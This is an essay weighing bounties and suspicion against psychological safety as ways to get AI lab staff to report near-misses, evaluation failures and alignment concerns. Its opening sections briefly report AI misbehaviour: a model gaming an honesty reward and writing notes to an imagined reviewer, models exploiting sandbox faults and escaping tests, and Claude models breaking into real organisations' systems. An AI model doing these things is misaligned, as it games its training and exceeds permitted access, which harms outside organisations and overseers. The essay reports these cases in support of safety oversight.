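# Does mutual suspicion among staff help or harm safety reporting in AI labs?

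## Safety reports in AI labs and three sources of suspicion

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Before a lab releases a model, its staff test it for dangerous abilities and signs of unintended behavior. Tests can go wrong, and staff can make mistakes in setting them up. A lab learns of many such mistakes only if someone on staff reports them, so its safety work depends partly on whether staff trust the people they work with. Mutual suspicion means that staff expect colleagues or managers may use what they say or do against them. Some writers want more of it in AI labs, at least among people who might hide a danger. Others think it would silence the staff whose warnings a lab most needs.

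### What there is to report

A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several. The company, which makes the Claude models, reviewed its own recent tests and found faults in some of its sandboxes, the sealed computing environments in which a lab runs a model it does not yet trust. Models had used these faults but had not compromised anything outside the sandboxes.

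An evaluation failure is a safety test that somebody ran wrongly, that missed a danger, or that gave an unreliable result. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The exercise was to break into the computers of fictional companies, and the models' instructions stated that they had no internet access. They did have access, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other.

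An alignment concern is a staff member's worry that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its makers did not intend. It can start from something small that a tired researcher could easily dismiss and not report. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, kept leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy.

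Outsiders have little chance of catching any of this. Claude broke into three organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic had reached when it published its account had noticed. The earliest break-ins dated from April 2026, but Anthropic and Irregular did not find out until late July. OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test, which prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs.

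Labs also publish little of what they do know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored 14 major developers on openness in 2024. They averaged 31% for information on how they reduce risks. Fuller publication would help only partly because, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, the people who built a model are often the only ones who know enough to recognise its dangers. When a company does publish an account of a problem, it tends to write "we noticed", so readers cannot tell whether the first person to notice was thanked or had to raise the matter three times.

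### An engineer finds an open connection

Suppose an engineer at a lab sets up a test environment and discovers a week later that they had mistakenly given it internet access. The model never used the connection. Nobody else knows about it, and the engineer can close it in a minute. What would make them report the mistake?

The lab has good reason to want the report, because the same mistake may exist in other environments where a model will find it. By September 2026 Anthropic had counted four break-in incidents, and it reported that all four came from tests built by the same partner. Nobody there had noticed the open connections, so nobody had anything to admit. But if one person had noticed one in the spring and reported it, someone might have checked the rest. Engineers in industries where failures kill people treat near-misses as early warnings for this reason. *Frontier AI Auditing*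 (2026) applies this idea to AI, advising auditors to examine whether a company's culture seeks out hidden flaws before they cause incidents.

The engineer's own incentives are different. Staying silent does them no immediate harm, while a report invites questions about their competence. Mandatory reporting may not change this much. Bommasani and colleagues mention evidence that many people fail to report adverse reactions to vaccines even where the law requires it. American aviation's reporting systems try to change the incentives by accepting confidential reports and offering limited immunity from enforcement, so that people will describe safety problems without fear of punishment.

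### Four kinds of report

If the engineer tells a manager or the safety team, that is a self-report, meaning an internal report by the person who made the error. The engineer gives evidence against themselves and risks blame, perhaps a poor performance review or a reputation for carelessness.

A teammate might notice the open connection first and report it. The teammate has done nothing wrong and need not fear blame, but colleagues may start to see them as an informer and stop showing them unfinished work, where many mistakes are easiest to spot.

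Reporting on management is riskier, because the reporter depends on the people they accuse for pay and promotion. For example, the engineer's manager might hear of the mistake and leave it out of the safety documents because a release is due. Bullock and Arnold imagine a more serious case, in which a lab's own test shows that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the lab adds safeguards that its staff believe anyone could bypass, releases the model, and misrepresents the test results in public. Writing in 2025, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether this would break any law, and doubted that an employee fired for telling the government would have any legal remedy.

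Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the usual chain of command. An employee who bypasses a manager and reports to the board is therefore a whistleblower. Employees who report to an outside body, such as a regulator or a newspaper, also risk a lawsuit, because lab staff commonly sign confidentiality agreements.

The best numbers on what happens to whistleblowers come from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of them (the range allows for cases with missing information), and 20–30% lost their jobs unjustly. Half first reported internally, but at least 83% had gone outside the organisation by their last report. Fear of retaliation and doubt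 that anyone would act on their reports were about equally common reasons for holding back.

These are famous cases in which the whistleblower did get the story out, so they are limited evidence about the engineer. Someone who told a manager about a fault and soon saw it fixed does not appear on lists of notable whistleblowers. The figures describe cases where internal reporting had already failed or the whistleblower never tried it. They do suggest that the kinds of report overlap. Between a fifth and a third of the 30 whistleblowers had taken some part in the wrongdoing they exposed, so reporting on others also meant reporting on themselves.

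### Three sources of suspicion

Bounties, which pay people whose reports lead to proof of a violation, can give colleagues a financial reason to watch one another. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their tips bring in, and Beri and Baker suggest a larger share for AI. Some proposals go further, such as fine-insured bounties, under which the offender's fine goes to whoever reported the offence and insurance guarantees the payment. A sensible scheme would probably not count an honest mistake with a network setting as a violation, but the engineer who made the mistake may not be sure of that, or sure that a teammate knows it.

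Employers create a different kind of suspicion when they monitor staff and investigate leaks. Bullock and Arnold accept that companies have a legitimate interest in guarding their secrets. But a search for someone who passed a secret to a competitor can also expose someone who discussed a safety concern with an outside researcher, so staff have to guess which of the two their employer is looking for. OpenAI's motive became the subject of a public dispute in the autumn of 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The researchers said in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that this was a pretext, which OpenAI denies.

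The last source is fear of retaliation for reporting, whether by dismissal, demotion, exclusion or legal threat. The public debate about AI labs began with this fear. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

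A few weeks later, on June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that labs know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Without effective oversight, they said, current and former staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Yet confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking to anyone except the companies, and ordinary whistleblower laws covered illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

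The signatories asked the labs to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no use of a person's earned equity to punish it;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak publicly so long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

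They conceded something in return. Once a proper anonymous channel existed, staff should try it before going public.

Six of the letter's thirteen signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The company replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. So the hotline had not been enough to make those four feel safe signing a public letter by name. Thirteen people who chose to sign a protest are a poor guide to what most lab staff feel, and better numbers are scarce. AIWI, a group that studies how people in AI raise concerns, has invited employees of six labs to an anonymous survey and plans to publish a report.

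The letter was about staff and management, and doesn't cover how employees should treat a colleague's mistake or their own. Leak investigations and fear of retaliation also create distrust between staff and management, and may even draw colleagues closer together. Rewards for informing make colleagues distrust each other. A remedy for one kind of distrust can therefore fail to address the other. Even if the engineer's lab promises never to punish anyone for raising a concern, a teammate could still stand to collect a bounty for reporting the mistake. The engineer may also still expect a manager to hold the mistake against them after the lab bans bounties.

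### Where the positions part

Two ideas from outside AI recur in the dispute. Psychological safety is the shared belief in a team that members can admit errors, ask questions and disagree without being punished or humiliated. Just culture is a policy that excuses honest error, corrects risky habits and punishes only recklessness or intent. Under such a policy, an engineer who misread a network setting would face no penalty. One who habitually skipped a final check, as everyone on the team did, would get retraining, probably along with the rest of the team. One who saw a warning and switched it off to meet a deadline could lose their job. A company can write a just-culture policy, but it cannot order its staff to believe in it, and psychological safety depends on that belief.

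Those who favour suspicion argue that if any colleague could earn a large bounty by exposing a hidden danger, few people would dare to hide one, because they couldn't count on others to keep quiet. Their opponents argue that people who distrust their colleagues stop admitting errors and doubts, so the lab loses warnings that nobody else can give it. A third camp would protect people who admit honest errors, pay bounties to those who expose concealment, and punish those who conceal.

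Researchers disagree about whether blame-free reform works. An engineer may not believe a promise of no punishment, or may believe it and take less care next time.

They also disagree about how rewards affect reporting. At least 87% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers acted partly from conscience, but that may not mean money matters little. Only four of the 30 used a legal route that could have paid them, and the sample leaves out everyone who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, the people a bounty is meant to persuade to report.

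It is unclear whether monitoring can replace candid reports from staff. Anthropic found its break-ins without a report from anyone, by searching the records of what its models had done. In its training work, however, the company found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed sound warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed training tasks in use for longer. Software can flag an open connection, but it may not detect a doubt that an engineer has never written down. If a lab starts reading employees' messages to look for signs of doubt, staff may resent this far more than the monitoring of models.

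The last disagreement is over whether honest error or concealment harms labs more. Anthropic says its 2026 incidents began with misunderstandings and misconfigured machines, which would favour leniency. But successful concealment leaves nothing to publish, so the known incidents will overstate the share of trouble caused by honest error. If honest error is still the bigger problem, frightening engineers does a lab more harm than good, but if concealment is, the greater danger is a manager who can rely on the whole team to say nothing.

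## The case that suspicion helps

Much of the case for making colleagues' silence risky comes from Robin Hanson, an economist writing about crime and the police. In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, Hanson argues that police corruption and mistreatment persist because officers can coordinate to protect one another behind a "blue wall of silence". To break that silence, Hanson proposes large cash bounties for anyone who can prove a violation, including one by another enforcer. With enough people competing for the money, few offenders could be confident of getting away with it.

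### Offence, fine, bounty and insurer

Hanson calls this system a fine-insured bounty. *The Hook*, an essay on the Extinction Bounties website, which promotes using the system against dangerous research, illustrates it with litter. In the example, dropping a candy wrapper on the sidewalk carries a $1,000 fine, which goes to whoever reports the offender first. A $50 camera would soon pay for itself, so some people would start watching for litter as a business. A careful person might pay an insurer $5 a year to cover 90% of the fine for a first offence. The insurer loses money if too many customers drop litter, so it has a reason to find out which ones do.

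Hanson's version would cover almost all crime, and it sets the amounts more carefully. *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, a follow-up essay, sets the fine at the harm one more offence would cause, divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement. If an offence does $1 million of harm and hunters catch one offender in four, the fine is $4 million plus enforcement costs. On average, offenders then pay for the full harm even though they escape three times in four.

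Bounty hunters can be professionals or people who come across evidence by chance. They gather proof at their own expense and collect only if a court convicts. Hanson expects the bounty to be well below the fine. Competing hunters will spend roughly as much on investigating as they expect to earn, so if the bounty were nearly as large as the fine, investigation would make up most of the crime's cost to society. The bounty could also rise over time, so that easy cases stay cheap and hard ones attract more effort.

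Everybody must also carry at least a few million dollars of insurance against fines, so that someone can always pay. *Who Vouches For You?*, another of Hanson's essays, lists terms clients might accept for a lower premium, such as a curfew, an insurer who reads their emails, or shared liability with friends. Friends who share liability have a reason to watch one another even if none of them would claim a bounty.

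### A bounty on AI development

Andrew Quinn proposed using the system against AI development in 2022 and published a longer report in April 2025, which Quinn acknowledges drafting with an AI research tool. The website Extinction Bounties develops the same idea, with huge fines for activities that could wipe out humanity, such as training a new frontier AI model, and payments to anyone in the world whose evidence leads to a conviction.

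Under the heading "No One to Trust", Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* describes a lab where any co-worker, intern or boss might be secretly documenting the project in the hope of a life-changing reward. Secrecy would become expensive, and obeying the law would become the safest choice. Insurers would audit anyone working near AI, and bounty hunters would pursue anyone the insurers had dropped. Extinction Bounties expects a "culture of safety" to follow.

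Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* values each life at $10 million and multiplies by 8.2 billion people, so even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would justify a fine of $82 billion. No ordinary offender could pay that, but the essay suggests that about $1 million per person would be enough to deter people, because those who can build frontier models have plenty of other good jobs available. Hunters could claim again for each further period of work, perhaps every day, so that nobody could pay once and carry on.

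The plan in *The Goal* aims to stop labs from building stronger models and to make researchers change jobs. It treats the models of its day as acceptable and training a more powerful one as probably an offence. A government that wanted better safety reports from working labs would have to choose a narrower offence, such as hiding a failed evaluation from a regulator. It could keep the same fines, bounties and insurers, and expect them to work for the same reason, that people who hide something together have to trust each other.

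### The odds that someone talks

Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* argues that large groups are especially vulnerable. Suppose that each of n people who know a secret has a chance p of informing, and that they decide independently. Each keeps quiet with probability 1-p, so all of them keep quiet with probability (1-p)^n, and the chance that at least one informs is 1-(1-p)^n. For 100 people at 1% each, that comes to 63%. If a bounty raises each person's chance to 3%, the result is 95%. (Quinn's 2025 report prints the formula as 1-p^n, which would make a lone person with a 1% chance of informing 99% likely to do it. The report's figures use the correct formula.)

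A lab can make a secret much safer by telling fewer people. If only 10 people know, the chance that at least one informs is about 10% when each has a 1% chance of doing so, and about 26% when each has a 3% chance. But the risk grows the longer the secret has to be kept. If each of the ten has a 1% chance of informing every month, the chance that somebody does so within a year is about 70%. *An Experimental Study of Leniency Programs*, by Hamaguchi and Kawagoe, gives some experimental support for the effect of group size. Among players who were colluding on prices, groups of seven broke up more often than pairs.

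The weak point is the assumption that people decide independently. Staff at a lab have the same employer and often agree about how dangerous their work is. Suppose two labs have 100 people each. Staff at the first believe in the secret project, and each has a 0.1% chance of informing. Staff at the second have doubts, and each has a 5.9% chance. The average is still 3%, but the chance that someone informs is about 10% at the first lab and almost 100% at the second. The average of those two chances is 55%, compared with 95% if every person at both labs had a 3% chance. In the extreme case, where either everyone informs or nobody does, the chance is 3%, however many people know. A secret project is also more likely to start at the first lab, because its staff are loyal.

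When each person's decision depends on what colleagues do, that can also encourage reporting. People who suspect that a colleague is about to report could lose the bounty and be fined if they wait, so a single rumour might make many of them rush to report.

### Paying the fine to yourself

Accomplices usually have a good reason not to inform, because the evidence incriminates them as well. Extinction Bounties proposes removing this obstacle by paying the reporter the whole fine. Accomplices who inform would then pay their own fine to themselves and collect everyone else's. In a group of ten with a fine of $1 million each, the first to inform would gain $9 million and each of the others would lose $1 million.

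*The Gist* illustrates this with a story about a drug dealer who learns that the police will pay $100,000 for each person convicted. The dealer and two runners report the whole network, including themselves. They earn $1.7 million for the 17 other people convicted on their evidence, and they get their own fines back. Nobody guesses who informed, because the informers were fined too. Although the story is about distrust, the plan depends on the three informers trusting each other while the bounty turns them against everyone else in the network.

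People who turn themselves in still face penalties. According to Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?*, they acquire a permanent record and their premiums go up. After a serious offence, they could expect never to work in the field again, because hiring them would raise an employer's insurance costs. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson would also treat them less generously, giving offenders who confess quickly a lower fine but no bounty.

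Hanson's rule avoids a loophole that would exist if the whole fine went to the reporter. A team that broke the law could choose one member to report everybody and hand the money back afterwards. They would all have records but would lose no money.

### Cartels in the laboratory

Extinction Bounties cites American whistleblower rewards as evidence that bounties work, but paying someone to expose a fraud does not show that distrust would have prevented it. Antitrust law offers a closer test. When firms form a cartel by secretly agreeing to keep prices high, leniency programmes spare the first firm to confess the fine that the others pay. But nobody can count hidden cartels, so it is hard to tell how many cartels a leniency programme prevents.

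In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) got round this by creating cartels in a laboratory. In Stockholm and Rome, 390 participants played the part of firms, in anonymous pairs and for real money. In each round, both players chose a price from 0 to 12. Each earned 100 points if both charged 3, the competitive price, and 180 if both charged 9. But a player who charged 7 while the other charged 9 earned 296 and left the other with 20. Before choosing, the players could agree to discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel.

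The experiment mainly compared four sets of rules. Under the first, cartels carried no penalty. The other three gave the authorities a 10% chance in each round of discovering a cartel and fining both members 200 points. Players could also report their own cartel, either secretly, before they saw each other's prices, or openly afterwards. Under ordinary fines, a player who reported still paid. Under leniency, a player who reported alone paid nothing, and under rewards that player also received the other player's fine.

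| Rules | Attempts to form a cartel | Rounds with a cartel | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84% | 96% | 4.9 |
| Ordinary fines | 57% | 58% | 5.3 |
| Leniency | 38% | 26% | 4.8 |
| Rewards | 48% | 23% | 4.0 |

Leniency more than halved the share of rounds with a cartel, compared with ordinary fines. Rewards did about as well, although more players tried to form cartels, mostly to betray the other player. Players formed 120 cartels under rewards and reported 118 of them in the same round. Hanson warns that bounty hunters may create crimes to collect the bounty, and these players did something close to that. An employee hoping for a bounty could likewise encourage a colleague to break a rule.

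The cartels that formed despite leniency were more stable, with members undercutting the agreed price 37% of the time, compared with 56% when cartels carried no penalty. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that players stayed loyal because a betrayal would lead to a long price war. As a result, average prices under leniency were almost the same as with no penalty. If labs behaved the same way, bounties would reduce the number of conspiracies, but the remaining ones would involve the people who trusted each other most.

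In a second experiment, *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) tested whether fear of betrayal alone could deter people. They combined earlier sessions with new ones, using 256 students in Rome. In some sessions the authorities could not discover a cartel, so only a player's own report could lead to a fine, which was now 1,000 points. With leniency, attempts to form a cartel were nearly 50 percentage points lower than with no penalty, and 25.8 percentage points lower than with the same fine but no leniency. Adding a 2% chance of discovery lowered attempts by 16 percentage points when there was no leniency, but made no significant difference when there was, presumably because players were already more worried about each other.

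Bigoni and colleagues describe this as a higher demand for trust, meaning how likely a partner must be to stay loyal for keeping the agreement to earn more than cheating. A rough calculation from their game's payoffs assumes that a cheat undercuts from 9 to 7, that cheating ends cooperation for good, and that the game has an 85% chance of continuing after each round, as it did in the experiment. If your partner is loyal, keeping the agreement earns you 337 points more than cheating. If your partner cheats, it earns you 151 points less. Keeping the agreement therefore earns more on average if the chance that your partner is loyal exceeds 151/(151+337), or 31%.

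With leniency and a 1,000-point fine, a player who cheats also reports the cartel, so a loyal player with a disloyal partner is fined the full amount. If both cheat and report, each is fined 500 points. A player who stays loyal to a cheat now loses 651 points compared with cheating too, which is 500 more than before. The threshold rises to 651/(651+337), or 66%. Two people who each thought the other 50% likely to stay loyal would have formed a cartel under the old rules but not under the new ones.

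This evidence may not apply to AI labs. The players were strangers, and 1,000 points were worth €5. Field evidence is also mixed. Bigoni and colleagues cite Miller (2009), who found that changes to the American leniency programme in 1993 increased deterrence, and Brenner (2009), who found no significant increase after the European Union introduced its programme in 1996. Cartel members also know that they are in a cartel, whereas a team that plays down a worrying test result may sincerely believe that the model is safe, so its members may see nothing to report.

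In the first experiment, the damage to trust also outlasted the cartel. After a conviction under ordinary fines, pairs that did not form a new cartel gradually raised prices again without discussing them. Under leniency, where one player had usually betrayed the other, prices stayed close to the competitive level. Lasting distrust is good for customers, but a safety team has to keep working together after someone informs.

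### Hush money, false tips and chilled research

Supporters of bounties admit several problems. One is that a hunter may prefer to sell their silence. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* imagines a lab that faces a $50 million fine for secretly training a dangerous model. The hunter would receive $10 million of that fine, so the lab could offer them $15 million to say nothing, and both would come out ahead. A bounty equal to the fine would leave no room for such a deal. *Expand Bounty Hunting*, another of Hanson's essays, accepts that keeping bounties close to fines avoids many problems, although high fines and low bounties deter crime more cheaply.

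Hanson's *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* warns that such deals are risky for the offender. Another hunter may find the same evidence, the blackmailer may be bluffing or recording the conversation, and one payment does not prevent further demands. Where fines are more than about three times the bounty, Hanson would ban the deals and restrict contact between hunters and insurers. Under those restrictions, a hunter who sees that someone is about to commit a crime can no longer sell the insurer a warning, and earns nothing unless the crime goes ahead. Hanson suggests relying on insurers instead of hunters for prevention. In a lab with similar rules, a teammate who saw a colleague about to hide a test result might do better to wait until it was hidden before reporting it.

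Hanson is more relaxed about blackmail by amateurs, such as people who learn of a crime through their work, and might not prohibit it. This makes sense for deterrence, since the offender suffers whether exposed or blackmailed. But it would be bad for safety reporting, because a lab that paid an employee to keep quiet would lose money while the danger stayed secret.

A story in Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* has the same problem. An insurer buys leaked documents showing that an agricultural company has cut corners on site safety. It uses them to set premiums and privately warns one job applicant, but it does not go public because it lacks conclusive proof. The company goes bankrupt after insurers charge too much to cover its new hires, and the insurer is later rumoured to have sold the evidence to the company's founder. Insurers have stopped a dangerous business, but the neighbours never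 learn what was wrong with the site.

Extinction Bounties responds to the concern about false accusations by saying that hunters earn nothing without a conviction. Hanson would also make them pay for any harm they caused while pursuing a suspect, and insurance would protect ordinary engineers who faced a false charge. These are reasonable answers for cases that reach a court, but they do less to help an engineer whose colleagues have started collecting evidence just in case.

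The last admitted problem is that researchers might avoid any advanced work, including work that would make AI safer, for fear of breaking a rule by accident. *The Catches* attributes this to large fines combined with poorly defined violations. Yet *The Goal* says the definition of an offence probably should stay "a little fuzzy", and it proposes fines that could bankrupt a person. Someone testing a model for dangerous abilities would want to know exactly what counts as an offence before starting.

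### Where near-misses fit

None of these essays discusses how bounties would affect the reporting of honest errors, and Extinction Bounties lists no page on near-misses. Hanson's system is for crime, where people plan to take something from others and hide the evidence. *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* leaves accidents and "mild sloppy selfishness" to ordinary civil law, under which the people harmed bring their own cases. That works badly for a near-miss, since nobody was harmed.

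Insurers are the part of the scheme most likely to care about near-misses. *The Forward* credits them with much of modern air travel's safety, because they refused to cover airlines that fell short on maintenance and training. But American aviation also has confidential reporting with limited immunity, so its record doesn't show that financial pressure alone would have been enough. An AI insurer might lower premiums for engineers who reported their mistakes, since the reports would help it price risk, or raise them, since a mistake is evidence of carelessness. Extinction Bounties expects premiums to jump for people who confess to an offence.

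Supporters of suspicion could still argue for using it here. Suppose a lab made it an offence to hide a near-miss, excused anyone who reported their own within a week, and after that paid a bounty to whoever exposed it. An engineer who had left a test environment connected to the internet would then have a reason to report the mistake before a teammate did, just as a cartel member has a reason to confess first. That incentive depends on the engineer believing a teammate might find out. If nobody else could have noticed the connection, the lab learns of the mistake only if the engineer is willing to admit it.

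## The case that suspicion harms

Much of the research on when team members will admit a mistake that nobody else has noticed draws on the idea of psychological safety, which Edmondson (1999) applied to whole teams in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. People admit errors and question plans less often when their colleagues make it feel dangerous, so a lab may never hear about the engineer's open connection.

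### Why doubts go first

Someone who admits a mistake risks looking incompetent right away, perhaps in front of the people who decide on promotions, pay and projects. The benefit comes later, if at all, and the whole team shares it. Edmondson argues that people who worry about seeming incompetent find it easy to discount the harm their silence does to the team.

This can happen without anyone making a threat. Edmondson describes beliefs about how colleagues will react as automatic judgements that people rarely examine. A manager's sigh at a question may be enough to change those beliefs.

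A rough model, which isn't Edmondson's, shows which reports disappear first. Suppose a person thinks their worry has a chance q of being justified, values preventing the harm at v, and expects speaking up to hurt them by c. They speak up if q × v is greater than c, so q must be greater than c/v. If v is 20 times c, they will mention anything with more than a 5% chance of being real. If distrust triples c, the threshold rises to 15%. Someone who is 80% sure of a danger still speaks up, but someone with a 10% hunch no longer does.

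Many alignment concerns start as hunches, like the one a researcher might have had on first seeing Mythos Preview's notes to "the reviewer". Admissions of error are vulnerable to suspicion for a different reason. The people who make them are already taking a large personal risk.

A bounty rewards only some reports. Under Hanson's scheme, a hunter collects only if a court convicts, and a 10% hunch is not enough for a conviction. The bounty therefore doesn't encourage people to voice doubts, and any distrust it creates makes doing so harder.

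### Drug errors in eight hospital units

Edmondson's first evidence came from a study with an unexpected result, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She had expected to find fewer drug errors in well-led hospital units. The study covered eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reviewing patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Separately, 159 nurses, physicians and pharmacists filled in a survey about their unit.

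Investigators found more errors where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly, the opposite of what Edmondson had expected. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. The pattern held when Edmondson allowed for how ill the patients were.

Edmondson suspected that staff in the well-led units were more willing to report errors and might not be making more of them. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed each unit and ranked all eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place.

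The way errors came to light also fits this explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only because staff had volunteered them, but 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts, which was too weak to rule out chance. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error showed no relationship with leadership.

Nurses in different units of the same hospital described very different attitudes to mistakes. One said "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", and another said, "You get put on trial!" According to Harvard Magazine, managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those in more open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

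With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson also directly measured willingness to report, but its correlation of 0.55 with the error rate was not statistically significant. She acknowledged that the study could not separate the errors people made from the errors that came to light. The study is reasonable evidence that staff report more under some managers than others, but it can't show that patients were safer under those managers.

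### Fifty-one teams at a furniture maker

The 1999 study was larger and covered less dangerous work. Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture company, in departments from sales to manufacturing. She asked them, among other things, whether their team held mistakes against people and whether anyone on it would deliberately undermine their efforts. A low score therefore meant something close to mutual suspicion.

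Members also rated how much their team learned, for example by discussing errors or asking outsiders for feedback, and managers outside the team who received its work rated the same thing. Differences in psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in members' ratings and 35% in managers' ratings. The managers' figure is more trustworthy, because members who like their team may rate it highly on everything.

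Managers also judged that teams that learned more did better work. Once Edmondson controlled for learning, psychological safety had no significant further link with performance, as one would expect if safety helps by getting people to talk about problems. But Edmondson collected the ratings at about the same time, so it remains possible that success makes a team feel safe.

Members of the same team tended to agree about how safe their team was, while teams within the company differed a great deal. The same may be true of AI labs. One team might discuss every failed test while another hides its failures, and a company-wide average would conceal the difference.

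Edmondson also distinguishes psychological safety from closeness, since members of a close group may be reluctant to disagree. The distinction applies to the police, one of Hanson's examples. An officer who breaks the "blue wall of silence" can expect colleagues to retaliate, so by Edmondson's reasoning a unit that covers up misconduct has too little psychological safety, however loyal its members are. Hanson and Edmondson would both want that officer to speak, but Hanson would make it riskier to stay silent, while Edmondson's work suggests reducing the risk of speaking up.

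### Larger samples, and what they leave out

*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups, and adjusted the correlations for imprecise measurement. "Voice" means speaking up with suggestions for improvement.

| Correlation of psychological safety with | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
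| Information sharing | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Voice | 0.31 | too few studies |

A correlation of 0.31 is modest, since psychological safety then accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in voice. The performance result is less reliable than it looks. Among individuals, the correlation was 0.40 when performance was rated subjectively but only 0.07 when it was measured objectively. It was also much higher in published studies (0.54) than in unpublished ones (0.19). The links with learning and information sharing were more reliable, with no significant difference between published and unpublished studies.

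Frazier and colleagues also found that psychological safety correlated with support from peers (0.62) and good relations with leaders (0.44). The figure for peers comes from only six samples, but it suggests that distrust among colleagues could do as much damage as a bad manager.

They did not examine error reporting, so the closest evidence comes from nursing. *Nurses fearing retaliation don’t report medication errors, near misses*, from AONL, an association of nursing leaders, describes a review of 42 studies published up to 2023, which found that nurses' decisions to report depended mainly on how they expected superiors, colleagues and patients to react. PSNet's *A study of error reporting by nurses* (2023) summarises a survey of more than 650 nurses and nurse managers that also linked psychological safety to speaking up.

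*Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses* reports on 408 nurses in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Of these, 213 agreed that they would rather not report a medication error than look incompetent in front of coworkers, and the same number would rather not report one for fear of their manager's reaction. But answers to the different questions were so similar that many nurses may have been expressing a general dread of reporting.

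Surveys like this measure what people think they would do. A nurse who would rather keep quiet may still report an error because a patient is getting worse or a colleague saw it happen. Other nurses may hide more than they would admit to a researcher.

Supporters of bounties can also find some evidence in this literature. AONL's *Cultures of silence among health professionals threaten patient safety, study finds* describes a survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and administrators, in which 32% said they speak up when they see colleagues do something potentially harmful. That was up from 10% in 2005, but about two-thirds still don't speak up.

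### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

In March 2022, a jury convicted RaDonda Vaught, an American nurse, over a mistake she had reported herself. In December 2017, while working at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, she needed a sedative called Versed from an automated medicine cabinet. Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?* explains that she typed "VE", not realising that the cabinet used the drug's generic name. She then overrode the system, searched again and took out vecuronium, which causes paralysis, and the patient died.

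Vaught reported the error promptly, and the hospital fired her eight days later, according to Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*. UTCLE, which runs courses for lawyers, lists the later events in a timeline. In October 2018 an anonymous whistleblower told state and federal agencies about the error. The state nursing board decided that month not to discipline Vaught, but in 2021 it revoked her licence and fined her $3,000. A jury found her guilty of negligent homicide and gross neglect, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

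Professional bodies feared that nurses would stop reporting. The American Hospital Association warned of "a chilling effect" in a statement quoted by the insurer MLMIC. ECRI and ISMP's *Medication Errors are Complex; Criminal Charges Will Not Improve Care* warned of a possible "shutdown in reporting of adverse events".

Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one hospital between May and July 2022. The nurses expected the case to make people slower to report errors, or quicker to blame someone else. Some had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they hadn't reported them. Some would no longer accept spoken orders from doctors, even if that delayed a patient's care. One said the people you should be able to go to "may turn on you to protect themselves". A doctor in California told Fortune (2022) that a sizeable share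 of nurses had changed how they practised.

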